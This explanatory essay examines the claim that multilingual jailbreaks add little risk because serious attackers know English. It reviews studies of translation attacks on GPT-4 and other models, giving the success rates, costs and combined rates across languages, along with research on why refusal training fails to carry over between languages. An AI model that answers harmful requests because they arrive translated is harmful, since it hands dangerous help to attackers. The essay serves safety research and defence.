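# The "attackers can simply use English" argument against multilingual jailbreak risk

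## What does "attackers can simply use English" mean?

"Attackers can simply use English" is a reply to a concern about AI safety. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in a language its developer paid less attention to. People who give this reply think the problem hardly matters for the worst harms, because anyone able to do great harm already knows English and would get better help in it. But "can use English" has at least four meanings here, and showing that one is true does not show that the others are.

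### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict text across an enormous collection of writing, most of it English, as Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange note in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024). The model's knowledge and command of languages come mainly from this stage. After it, the model will continue almost any text, harmless or dangerous, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on human ratings. Annotators score the model's outputs, and the training makes the kinds of output that score well more likely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the main one in use. If annotators give high scores to outputs that politely decline to help with a weapon, the model learns to decline such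 requests. A refusal is a response in which the model declines a request that its developer has trained it not to answer.

Training a model to refuse does not generally remove what it knows. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training text or try to train the knowledge away afterwards, though Bengio and colleagues report that training it away has so far been hard to do robustly. A model that refuses to answer a question therefore often still has the knowledge to answer it. For this reason, many developers add a classifier safeguard, a separate system that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges.

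A jailbreak is any way of phrasing or presenting a request that gets a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. Yong explains in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2024) that the word comes from removing a manufacturer's software restrictions from a device. Bengio and colleagues mention one crowdsourcing effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers train their models against known attacks, and by early 2026 many leading models resisted most of the well-known methods, but attackers kept finding new ones.

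### Low-resource languages and translation attacks

Some jailbreaks work because of the language they are written in. A low-resource language has little digital text for a model to train on. Researchers commonly classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, call a language high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. Kanepajs and colleagues use the same cut-offs and classify more than 90% of the world's roughly 7,000 languages as low-resource.

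The label depends on how much web text exists in a language, so Bengali falls below the threshold in Deng and colleagues' scheme even though it has, by their figure, 285 million native speakers. The label is also rough, because a language's share of a web archive doesn't show how much a particular developer trained on that language or how much safety work went into it.

A translation attack is a jailbreak in which the attacker translates a request into another language, usually by machine, and translates the answer back. The attacker does not need to know the other language. Yong describes an early test of this method on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, using a public translation service.

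Deng and colleagues distinguish users who ask something in their own language and get an unsafe answer by accident from attackers who translate a harmful request on purpose. Only the second is a translation attack. Their main test of deliberate misuse also added a ready-made English jailbreak to each translated request, so those results reflect more than translation alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists other ways to use language to get past a safeguard in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), including mixing several languages in one request and writing a request in a different script. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

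### Uplift and catastrophic misuse

A model's answer may not help the person who asked for it, because it may be wrong or repeat what a quick web search would have found. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means available to them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that testers of dangerous capabilities measure uplift as well as whether the model obeys its developer's policy. To measure uplift, they need a baseline of the resources, expertise, time and tools the person would have had without the model.

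The wider literature uses "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research organisation RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but when it does, it means improvement from one model version to the next. In disputes about attackers, the relevant quantity is the attacker's gain over the baseline, which can depend heavily on what the baseline includes.

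Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It becomes catastrophic when the harm is large enough, but definitions differ on how large. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) collects several of them. Anthropic's refers to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is similar but also counts grave injuries. California's SB-53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets a much lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than a billion dollars in damage or loss.

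The definitions also differ on causation. Anthropic's covers harm that would not have occurred without the model, while California's law covers harm to which a model materially contributes, a test that is easier to meet when the attacker had other options. Somebody who thinks a model adds nothing because the attacker would have found another way relies on something like Anthropic's test.

The thresholds for harm on this scale vary more than the ways people fear it could happen. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, names cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, such as chemical and biological weapons. Much of what models refuse is far less harmful. The requests in Yong's account range from terrorism to insider trading and misleading reviews, and "attackers can simply use English" is an argument about only the most harmful of these.

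### The argument in steps

No named author seems to have defended the argument in print. It comes up in discussion, usually in a sentence or two. The version here is a reconstruction and doesn't represent any particular person's position.

1. Serious attackers, meaning people able to carry out a catastrophic attack, know English.
2. Models are most capable in English.
3. So weaker safeguards in other languages do not help serious attackers.

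The premise about attackers rests on the idea that catastrophic attacks take skill. Much scientific writing and most programming documentation are in English, so someone with the training to misuse either field has probably read English for years. A group could manage with one member who reads English.

Research supports the premise about models. Their training text is mostly English, and *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper by Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues that reviews 207 studies, reports that models' ability to follow instructions drops by 20 percentage points in low-resource languages. An attacker who wants careful technical help would therefore seem to have good reason to stay with English.

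Supporters of the argument deny that weaker safeguards in other languages belong on the list of catastrophic risks, next to weapons and cyberattacks, where they would compete for the testing time and money that developers set aside for those. Supporters can still accept that the gap exists. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety training rarely happens outside English, and that where it does, it covers a handful of high-resource languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reports significant progress on safety mechanisms for high-resource languages. Supporters can also want the gap closed for other reasons, such as making sure a chatbot treats a distressed teenager as carefully in Bengali as in English.

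Several publications take the contrary view. Yong warns that bad actors from high-resource language communities can use public translation tools to get around the safeguards. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) applies the security maxim about the weakest link, arguing that malicious people can exploit poor protection in some languages and that this threatens everyone. Kanepajs and colleagues connect the issue directly to large-scale harm, arguing that a model that is open to jailbreaks and also has dangerous capabilities contributes to systemic risk. None of these authors disputes that attackers know English, and their warnings are about attackers who do.

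### Four things "can use English" might mean

Suppose there is a woman called Dana. She has some technical training, she reads and writes only English, and she intends serious harm. She types a request into a chatbot in plain English, and the model refuses. (What she asked for can stay unspecified.)

Dana can use English in the sense that she understands it perfectly well, but she has just used it and got nothing, so in another sense she can't, at least for this. The argument moves from a premise about what Dana understands, that serious attackers know English, to a conclusion about what help she can get out of the model, which depends on the model's behaviour as well as hers. That step needs a further claim. People who use the slogan may have any of four such claims in mind, or may shift between them during a conversation.

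The *fluency claim* is that dangerous attackers read English, so a model's skill in other languages gives them nothing new. Dana reads English, so a second language would be useless to her if it changed only the wording of the model's answer. The general claim is true if practically everyone capable of causing a catastrophe can work from English material and that material contains what they need, but false if some capable groups work in other languages or if important knowledge is mainly available in them. The Frontier Model Forum raises both possibilities, saying that threat actors do not operate exclusively in English and that some relevant technical knowledge is found in non-English literature and communities.

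The *plain-request claim* is that an attacker may as well type the request in English. It concerns which requests the model will answer, so Dana's reading ability doesn't affect it. She has already tried the plain request in English, and the model refused. If it would also refuse in every other language, she lost nothing by using English, and her case is consistent with the claim. If it would answer a translation, English was the worse choice. More generally, the claim is true if models treat a dangerous request the same way in every language or are laxer in English, and false if they refuse requests in English that they answer in other languages.

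Someone who accepts that refusals differ by language may still make the *quality claim* that attackers will prefer English because its answers are better. Dana would lose some accuracy by using another language, because the model is weaker in it and her answer would depend on two rounds of machine translation. Researchers can measure how much she would lose. But she doesn't yet have an English answer to choose instead. The quality claim is true only if attackers can get an answer in English and it is noticeably better than the translated one.

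That leaves the *substitution claim*, which is that jailbreaks in English exist anyway, so weak safeguards in other languages add no risk. Its supporters can accept that the model refused Dana and that a translation might have worked, because she could also have looked for an English jailbreak or tried another company's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives some support to the idea that trying another model could work, since FAR.AI's testers found that some companies' defences are hardened while others fail quickly and cheaply. The claim is true if English jailbreaks are as easy for attackers to find and use as translation is, and give answers at least as useful. It is false if translation gets some attackers help that they would otherwise have missed, or lets them get it with less skill, time or money.

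The substitution claim is about the baseline for measuring uplift. The model may seem to help Dana a lot if her use of a translation attack is compared with having only a library and a search engine, but translation may add very little if she already has a working English jailbreak for the same model. Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that releasing a model adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Applied to languages, it would be the risk that a weak safeguard in one language adds to what attackers can already do in English. The size of that risk depends on which English jailbreaks a person like Dana could find and get to work, and her ability to read English does not settle that.

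## Can an English speaker get past a refusal through a language they do not know?

After the chatbot refuses her English request, Dana could paste it into an online translator and send the model the result. Yong and two colleagues at Brown University, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, tested this method in 2023 on that year's GPT-4. They found that the plain-request claim, that a model is at least as strict in any other language as it is in English, was false for that model.

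### The 2023 test on GPT-4

The team took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection that researchers use to test refusals, and used Google Translate to put each one into twelve languages. They classed four of these as low-resource (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani), four as medium-resource and four as high-resource. They sent every version, along with the English original, to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, with settings chosen to minimize randomness, and then used Google Translate to put the replies back into English.

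The researchers labelled each reply as a success for the attacker, a refusal or unclear. A reply was a success if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one step towards it. It was a refusal if the model declined, tried to dissuade the user or said it didn't understand the language. The unclear replies were mostly gibberish or misreadings of the request.

| Language of the request | Answered (%) | Refused (%) | Unclear (%) |
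|---|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 0.96 | 99.04 | 0.00 |
| Zulu | 53.08 | 17.12 | 29.80 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08 | 45.19 | 11.73 |
| Hmong | 28.85 | 4.62 | 66.53 |
| Guarani | 15.96 | 18.27 | 65.77 |

GPT-4 answered 5 of the 520 requests in English and 276 in Zulu. It answered 411 (79.04%) in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Since it answered only five in English, at least 406 of those 411 were requests that it refused in plain English but answered in translation.

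The effect depended on the language. GPT-4 answered fewer than 15% of requests in each medium- and high-resource language, and in Italian it answered 0.58%, slightly less than in English. Trying all four medium-resource languages got an answer to 21.92% of requests, and trying all four high-resource languages got an answer to 10.96%.

GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests, the lowest share for any language in the test, but about two-thirds of its Hmong replies were unclear, so a low refusal rate did not ensure a usable answer. Some replies repeated phrases until they made no sense. In others, GPT-4 named the language and translated the request into English instead of answering it. Zulu was more useful to an attacker because GPT-4 could work in it reasonably well, but its refusals were weak there because safety training had taught them mainly in English.

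The method was cheap. Yong's team puts the price of Google's paid translation service, which at the time covered 77 low-resource languages, at $0.02 per 1,000 characters. At that price, translating a 100-character request and a 2,000-character reply would have cost about four cents, and trying all four low-resource languages would have cost about seventeen. The researchers therefore warn about attackers who, like Dana, speak a high-resource language.

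They also compared translation with four jailbreaks from earlier work. The most effective, an English role-play prompt that was then the most popular on a public jailbreak site, got answers to 55.77% of the requests. The other three got answers to between 0.19% and 11.92%. Translation into Zulu alone therefore worked almost as often as the role-play prompt, without any special wording. The 79% figure is higher, but it allows the attacker four attempts at each request, while the role-play prompt had one.

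### The arithmetic of choosing a language

The combined figure matters because an attacker can try several languages. How much the extra languages help depends on whether the model answers the same requests in all of them.

If the successful requests in the four languages overlapped completely, every request that worked in any of the other three would also have worked in Zulu, and the combined rate would be Zulu's 53%. If they overlapped as little as possible, all 520 requests would have worked in at least one language, since the four separate rates add up to more than 100%.

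Independence lies in between. It would mean that a failed attempt in Zulu made a failed attempt in Hmong neither more nor less likely. The chance of failing in all four languages would then be the product of the four separate chances of failing:

0.469 × 0.569 × 0.712 × 0.840 ≈ 0.16

If success in one language were independent of success in another, about 84% of requests would have got an answer in at least one language. The actual figure was 79%, with 109 of the 520 requests failing in every language instead of the predicted 83 or so. Requests that worked in one language were therefore somewhat more likely than the rest to work in another. Perhaps some requests are so blatant that the model refuses them in any language it can read, or so awkwardly worded that they lose their meaning in translation. But the effect was mild, and adding three languages to Zulu still raised the share of requests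 answered from 53% to 79%.

Against someone who can choose the language, a safeguard is at most as strong as it is in its weakest language. It is usually a bit weaker, because trying other languages as well can add successes but can't take any away. GPT-4 withheld an answer from 99% of the requests in English. It withheld one from 47% when the attacker could use Zulu, and from 21% when the attacker could try all four low-resource languages.

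The average success rate understates the risk from attackers who choose their language, because they can use the one with the highest rate. Across the twelve translations the average was about 16%, and weighting the languages by number of speakers would probably lower it, since GPT-4's safeguards worked better in widely spoken languages. That weighted average is a reasonable guide to how often ordinary users will run into unsafe answers, because most of them write in a language they already speak.

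The combined rate does overstate the attacker's chances in one respect, because it counts a request as successful if any of the four replies was, which assumes that the attacker recognises the successful one. Dana could easily spot a refusal after translating it back, but she might not notice that a fluent reply was wrong. She would also be sending the same dangerous request several times, which a developer who monitors accounts could notice. The test didn't cover either problem.

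### Who is asking, and in what language

Deng and colleagues ran a similar test the same year on the same release of GPT-4 and on ChatGPT, which then used the older GPT-3.5. They built a new test set, MultiJail, from 315 English requests. They took 15 from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 300 from Anthropic's published collection of attempts to provoke harmful output. Native speakers translated all of them into nine languages, three from each resource level, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

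In the unintentional scenario, where users get unsafe answers by accident, the researchers sent the translated requests unchanged. In the intentional scenario, where users are deliberate attackers, they put an English jailbreak in front of each request, using the same role-play prompt that Yong's team had used for comparison. They measured the unsafe rate, the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply. GPT-4 graded the replies, after a pilot in which its labels agreed closely with those of human graders.

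| Requests sent | ChatGPT, unsafe (%) | GPT-4, unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional: English | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Unintentional: average of nine other languages | 10.19 | 5.96 |
| Unintentional: at least one of the nine | 44.76 | 27.30 |
| Intentional: English | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| Intentional: average of nine other languages | 80.92 | 40.71 |
| Intentional: at least one of the nine | 99.37 | 79.05 |

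In the unintentional scenario, the unsafe rate was higher in languages with less web text. It rose from 3.60% in the high-resource languages to 10.16% in the low-resource ones for GPT-4, and from 4.34% to 14.92% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages for 27.30% of prompts. That figure would be about 43% if the rates in each language were independent, so the unsafe answers overlapped across languages more than in the Brown test. Still, a person who could pick among the nine languages for each prompt would have succeeded more than four times as often as the average rate suggests.

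"Attackers can simply use English" is a fair reply to the worry that speakers of Bengali or Javanese will use weak safeguards in their own languages to cause a catastrophe. But the reply depends on the assumption that the language of a request shows who sent it. This is true in the unintentional scenario, where people write in the language they speak. The reply does not cover the intentional scenario, where attackers choose a language for its effect on the model and a request in Javanese may well come from an English speaker who does not know Javanese.

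The unintentional results are also evidence about attackers, because the two labels describe the users and the model receives only text. Dana would send a translated request with nothing added to it, so the rates in the upper half of the table apply to her, provided that machine translation works as well as a native speaker's translation. Deng and colleagues checked this on ChatGPT. The average unsafe rate was 11.15% with machine-translated requests, slightly higher than the 10.19% with human translations.

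The two teams used different requests and graders, but their GPT-4 results are close where the languages overlap. In Bengali, the Brown team got answers to 13.27% of its requests, and Deng and colleagues found an unsafe rate of 12.7%. For Chinese and Arabic, both teams' figures are between 2% and 4%. The much higher rates in the Brown test probably come from the languages themselves, since Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani have far less digital text than Bengali. The Brown team used a different classification and put Bengali in its medium group.

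In the intentional scenario, the English jailbreak alone raised GPT-4's unsafe rate from 0.95% to 28.25%, and putting the request in another language raised the average to 40.71%. With the jailbreak, the amount of text available in a language made little difference, since GPT-4's average was 40% for high-resource languages and 45% for low-resource ones. Deng and colleagues suspect that the malicious instructions dominate the model's decision. When they translated those instructions too, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, perhaps because the model no longer fully understood them.

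Later work also gives reason to doubt that switching languages reliably makes a jailbreak more effective. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) compared ten languages on six models and found high-resource languages safer for plain requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) found that a jailbreak that worked in English became weaker when combined with other languages. The plain translations are therefore the better test of the claim about plain requests, since they differ from the English version only in language.

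### What the tests leave open

The AdvBench requests are a poor sample of what an attacker seeking to cause a catastrophe would ask. AdvBench comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a paper on automated jailbreaks. The dataset began with 50 handwritten harmful requests, and a language model without safety training generated more in the same style. The resulting 520 requests are repetitive. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among them.

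Most AdvBench requests concern ordinary crime. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) manually sorted 150 requests from AdvBench and two similar collections and put about 74% of them under illegal activity or fraud. *HauntAttack* (2025) divides all of AdvBench into seven classes, including hacking, fraud, self-harm and stalking, but none specifically for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers may guard against requests about those weapons more carefully than requests about insider trading, in any language, but these two tests can't show whether they do.

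The chance of an unsafe answer seems to depend on the combination of a request's subject and language. When Deng and colleagues broke down ChatGPT's results by topic, they found that questions about weapons were much more likely to get an unsafe answer in one language, and questions about drug abuse in another. A low average rate of unsafe answers in a language therefore doesn't guarantee that the model handles every subject safely in that language.

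The Brown team's definition of success was also generous, since one applicable step was enough. One of the two successes printed in the paper is a Zulu request for a tool to get around government censorship. GPT-4 suggested a VPN, which is a widely known option. The other is a Scots Gaelic request for instructions for a homemade explosive, and the paper shows only the opening lines of the reply. Souly and colleagues sent the same request to the same release of GPT-4 three times. Each reply began much like the published one, then continued in generalities, with no useful information about explosives. In a later article, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) judged the Scots Gaelic attack "at best only partially successful".

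Yong's team had also noticed a difference in quality. They describe many of the translated replies as coherent, on topic and harmful, but found that replies to the English role-play jailbreak were more detailed and used more technical vocabulary. They attribute this to GPT-4 writing better in English.

These criticisms weaken the quality claim more than the plain-request claim. Dana's alternative to a vague translated answer was a refusal, since GPT-4 refused 515 of the 520 English requests. Even if the labels were so generous that only one in fifty of the 411 successes was of any use, that would leave about eight useful answers, more than the five requests that GPT-4 answered at all in English. Translation would still have an advantage over a plain English request, though a far smaller one than the headline result suggests.

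For some models, however, it is true that attackers can simply ask in English. Deng and colleagues also tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training. It gave unsafe replies to 57% of the English requests and to an average of 37% in the nine other languages, where many of its replies were irrelevant or garbled. English was the best choice for anyone misusing Vicuna, because the model had no real safeguard in English to get around and translation only made its answers worse. So the claim holds for models that hardly refuse anything in English, which are also the models an attacker has the least need to jailbreak.

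The argument could also hold for the opposite reason, if a developer made refusals equally strong in every language an attacker might try. Doing this for only some languages isn't enough, because an attacker can use one of the others. Deng and colleagues tested SeaLLM-v2, an open model that its developers had tuned for Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rate was between 3% and 6% in the three of those languages that MultiJail includes. In two languages outside that group, the rate was 26% and 30%, even though most of its other replies in those two were irrelevant or garbled.

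In 2023, GPT-4 and ChatGPT refused almost everything in English but much less in other languages, so the plain-request claim is false for models like these. Newer models vary widely. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that translated requests succeed against leading open models between under 1% and about 25% of the time, depending on the model and the language.

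## Why does a model answer in one language what it refuses in another?

In the 2023 test, GPT-4 refused harmful requests about as reliably in Italian as in English, often answered them in Zulu, and mostly produced unusable replies in Hmong. The two stages of training may explain the difference. A model first learns to use many languages by predicting text, including some that make up very little of its training data, but it is then trained to refuse mostly in English. As a result, it can follow requests in some languages in which it doesn't reliably refuse harmful ones. GPT-4 could do both in Italian, could mostly just follow requests in Zulu, and could do little of either in Hmong.

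A translated request is one case of what Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, call mismatched generalisation, in which safety training fails to carry over to inputs that the model can otherwise handle. Their main example is Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Large models learn enough Base64 from their training text to follow instructions in it, but safety training is unlikely to include refusals of Base64 requests.

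Wei and colleagues distinguish this mismatch from competing objectives, where the wording of a prompt makes a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. Popular English role-play jailbreaks work that way. Since the two weaknesses have different causes, a developer could train a model to resist role-play in English without much changing its behaviour in Zulu. Wei and colleagues argue that making the model larger could widen the mismatch, because a larger model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover.

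### Would refusal training in more languages close the gap?

Translating English refusal examples into languages such as Zulu or Hausa would solve the problem if a shortage of examples were the only cause. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this in *The Language Barrier*, after measuring the gap between languages in GPT-4. They machine-translated AdvBench requests and sorted GPT-4's replies into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. In nine high-resource languages, at least 98% of the replies were relevant, and at most 2% of the relevant ones were harmful. In nine low-resource languages, 65% to 82% were relevant, but 25% to 38% of those were harmful.

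The answers were more harmful and less relevant. In Hausa, 76% of the replies were relevant and 32% of those were harmful, so about 24% of all requests got a harmful answer.

For the training experiments, the researchers used Llama 2, an open model that Meta also released without safety training. They translated the same safety examples into five high-resource and five low-resource languages, so each language had an equal amount. They first trained the model to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning with translated human ratings. For comparison, they tested Meta's safety-trained chat version. The table gives the share of relevant replies that were harmful.

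| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource (%) | Low-resource (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 77.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| Trained on translated examples | 57.4 | 70.6 | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning added | 66.0 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 21.4 |

Before safety training, the model answered most harmful requests in any language, so there was almost no gap between languages. The gap opened because safety training worked better in high-resource languages, even when low-resource languages had just as many training examples. Reinforcement learning fell short partly because of the reward model, which scores answers during training. In low-resource languages, it correctly told good answers from bad ones 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

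Shen and colleagues trace the problem to pretraining. They argue that Llama 2 had seen too little Hausa or Igbo for safety training in those languages to work well. This is plausible, but their direct test of it is weak. When they repeated the safety training on a version of Llama 2 that had first been trained on more multilingual text, the share of harmful responses fell by 2.4 percentage points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Poor machine translation of the safety examples could also explain some of the difference.

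### A refusal direction shared across languages

With an open model, researchers can also look for the cause in the model's internal calculations. As the model processes a request, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a model that several of these studies use, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers average the lists for many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

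direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

The result is a direction in the space of all possible lists. Each request gets a score for how far along that direction it lies, and harmful requests should score higher. In earlier work in English, researchers found that a model stopped refusing when they removed the direction from its calculations, and refused even harmless requests when they added it.

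*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether other languages rely on the same direction, using harmful and harmless requests translated into 13 languages. Removing the English direction largely stopped refusals in every language where the models normally refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai had the same effect. A model therefore seems to learn one refusal mechanism and use it for many languages, which would explain why a model taught to refuse in English also refuses in Italian.

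In most languages, adding the English direction stopped Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, from answering any of the harmful requests, but in Yoruba it only cut the rate from 57% to 28%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less cleanly outside English, so some harmful requests don't trigger the refusal mechanism even though it is there. But their measure of separation fits this explanation poorly. By that measure, Llama 3.1 separated the two kinds of request better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German.

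One low-resource language is also weak evidence for a general claim. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, but tested only one model, Qwen2.5-14B. The model answered 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the refusal direction computed from English almost eliminated harmful answers in Belarusian, but only reduced them to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik didn't reliably control refusal in any language, including their own. Languages share the refusal mechanism to different degrees, and those in which the model already refuses share it more fully. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) adds that how much they share also depends on the model's architecture.

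### Is the harm signal too low, or missing?

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, either its activations don't mark the request as harmful, or they do but this doesn't lead to a refusal. Three studies from 2026 seem to disagree about which happens.

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue for the second. They tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They then computed a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others.

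The scores were judged by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower overall in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the level at which the models refuse.

AUC measures only how well harmful requests are ranked above harmless ones, so it can be high even when nearly every harmful request falls below the cut-off. Similarly, a thermometer that reads three degrees too low still ranks patients correctly from coolest to hottest, but a nurse who uses the normal cut-off will miss most of the fevers.

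Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reach a bleaker conclusion from Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and also rewrote them to suit local culture. The researchers then scored requests along the English direction and divided the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests in each language by the same gap in English. This ratio, which measures how much of the English signal remained, was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language in their main results. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

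Both findings can be true because one is about how requests rank and the other is about how large the signal is. Suppose harmful requests in English score 10 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the model refuses anything above 5. If harmful requests in Twi all score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0, about 10% of the English signal remains and the model refuses nothing. The AUC is still perfect, because every harmful request scores above every harmless one.

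The results for Amharic still conflict, though differences in method may be responsible. In six of Oppong and colleagues' twelve combinations, including Amharic in both Llama and Qwen, the remaining signal was slightly negative, meaning that harmful requests scored lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues found a ranking well above chance for Amharic in both models. The teams used different requests, and Oppong and colleagues computed their direction from English alone and took their main readings at one fixed layer. Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal lines up with the English one in later layers than the one normally used, so a reading at a single layer can miss it. Models also split Amharic words into many fragments, which Oppong and colleagues say probably distorts their measurements. They describe their evidence as correlational, whereas Aziz and colleagues changed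 the activations and saw refusals change too.

The third study, *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026), questions whether a high AUC shows that a model represents harm at all. Balani and Panda point out that Aziz and colleagues compared harmful requests with plainly innocent ones. The two kinds also differ in vocabulary and style, so a score could separate them without tracking harm. A harder comparison uses harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

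Balani and Panda trained a simple classifier on English activations from Qwen2.5-7B to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it to nine other languages. When the harmless requests were easy to distinguish, the AUC was at least 0.977 in every language. When they resembled harmful ones, it fell by an average of 0.017 in high-resource languages, 0.042 in medium-resource ones and 0.276 in low-resource ones. In Amharic it dropped to 0.561, barely better than guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse, gave similar results.

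Translation quality probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about equally well when the researchers translated the requests back into English, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and by less than 0.04 in the other two. But that check compares strings of letters, and one badly translated word can determine whether a look-alike request is harmful. The researchers also changed the harmful requests between the easy and hard tests, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop. And they measured only activations, not whether the models refused.

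The study therefore casts doubt more on an inference that Aziz and colleagues drew than on their data. A harm signal that separates a bomb request from a cake recipe may be real but crude. A model may also represent harm in Amharic in a form that a classifier trained on English can't detect.

Two further studies suggest that the answer depends on how well the model handles the language. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) trained classifiers on 18 languages, using harmless requests that matched the harmful ones in structure and length. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, the classifiers easily detected harm from the activations, but the signal was often too weak to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers performed close to chance in the later layers, so the signal itself seemed to break down.

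Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages. Its harm direction was nearly the same in all six languages they tested. The harm signal in the Indian languages was roughly 60% to 67% as strong as in English, but still far stronger than Oppong and colleagues found in models not built for African languages. The gap in refusals arose later in the model's calculations. The parts of the network most closely tied to harm were largely the same for English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but almost entirely different by the final layer. When the researchers boosted the harm signal at every step of writing a reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones.

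The distinction matters for someone like Dana, who needs the model to give a usable answer as well as not refuse. If the model interprets her translated request correctly but scores its harmfulness too low, its answer may be about as good as any other it gives in that language. If the harm signal is missing because the model can barely process the language, the answer is likely to be poor. All of this evidence comes from open models, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the much larger commercial systems in the same way.

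### Recalibration or new training

If the harm signal is present but too weak, a developer can repair the model without retraining it. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that uses the model's activations to classify requests as harmful or harmless. The system adds the harm direction for harmful requests and removes it for harmless ones. They set the classifier's threshold for each low-resource language using just 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Across the three models, refusals of harmful requests in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

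After the repair, the models still failed to refuse about a third of harmful requests, for different reasons. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, which a better threshold might fix. In Qwen, a better threshold wouldn't help with the 68% of failures that the classifier had correctly labelled harmful, because the model answered those requests even with the harm direction added. Calibrating the method on high-resource languages alone, without local examples, improved Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse at refusing selectively.

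Balani and Panda's results suggest that this test could have missed a problem, because its harmless requests were plainly innocent. If the signal in Amharic barely distinguishes dangerous questions from harmless look-alikes, a lower threshold would make the model refuse many of the look-alikes too. Balani and Panda propose testing any such safeguard on look-alikes first. They also suggest changing how models split words in languages such as Telugu, since heavy splitting was associated with larger drops in AUC, although nine languages were too few to show that splitting caused the drops.

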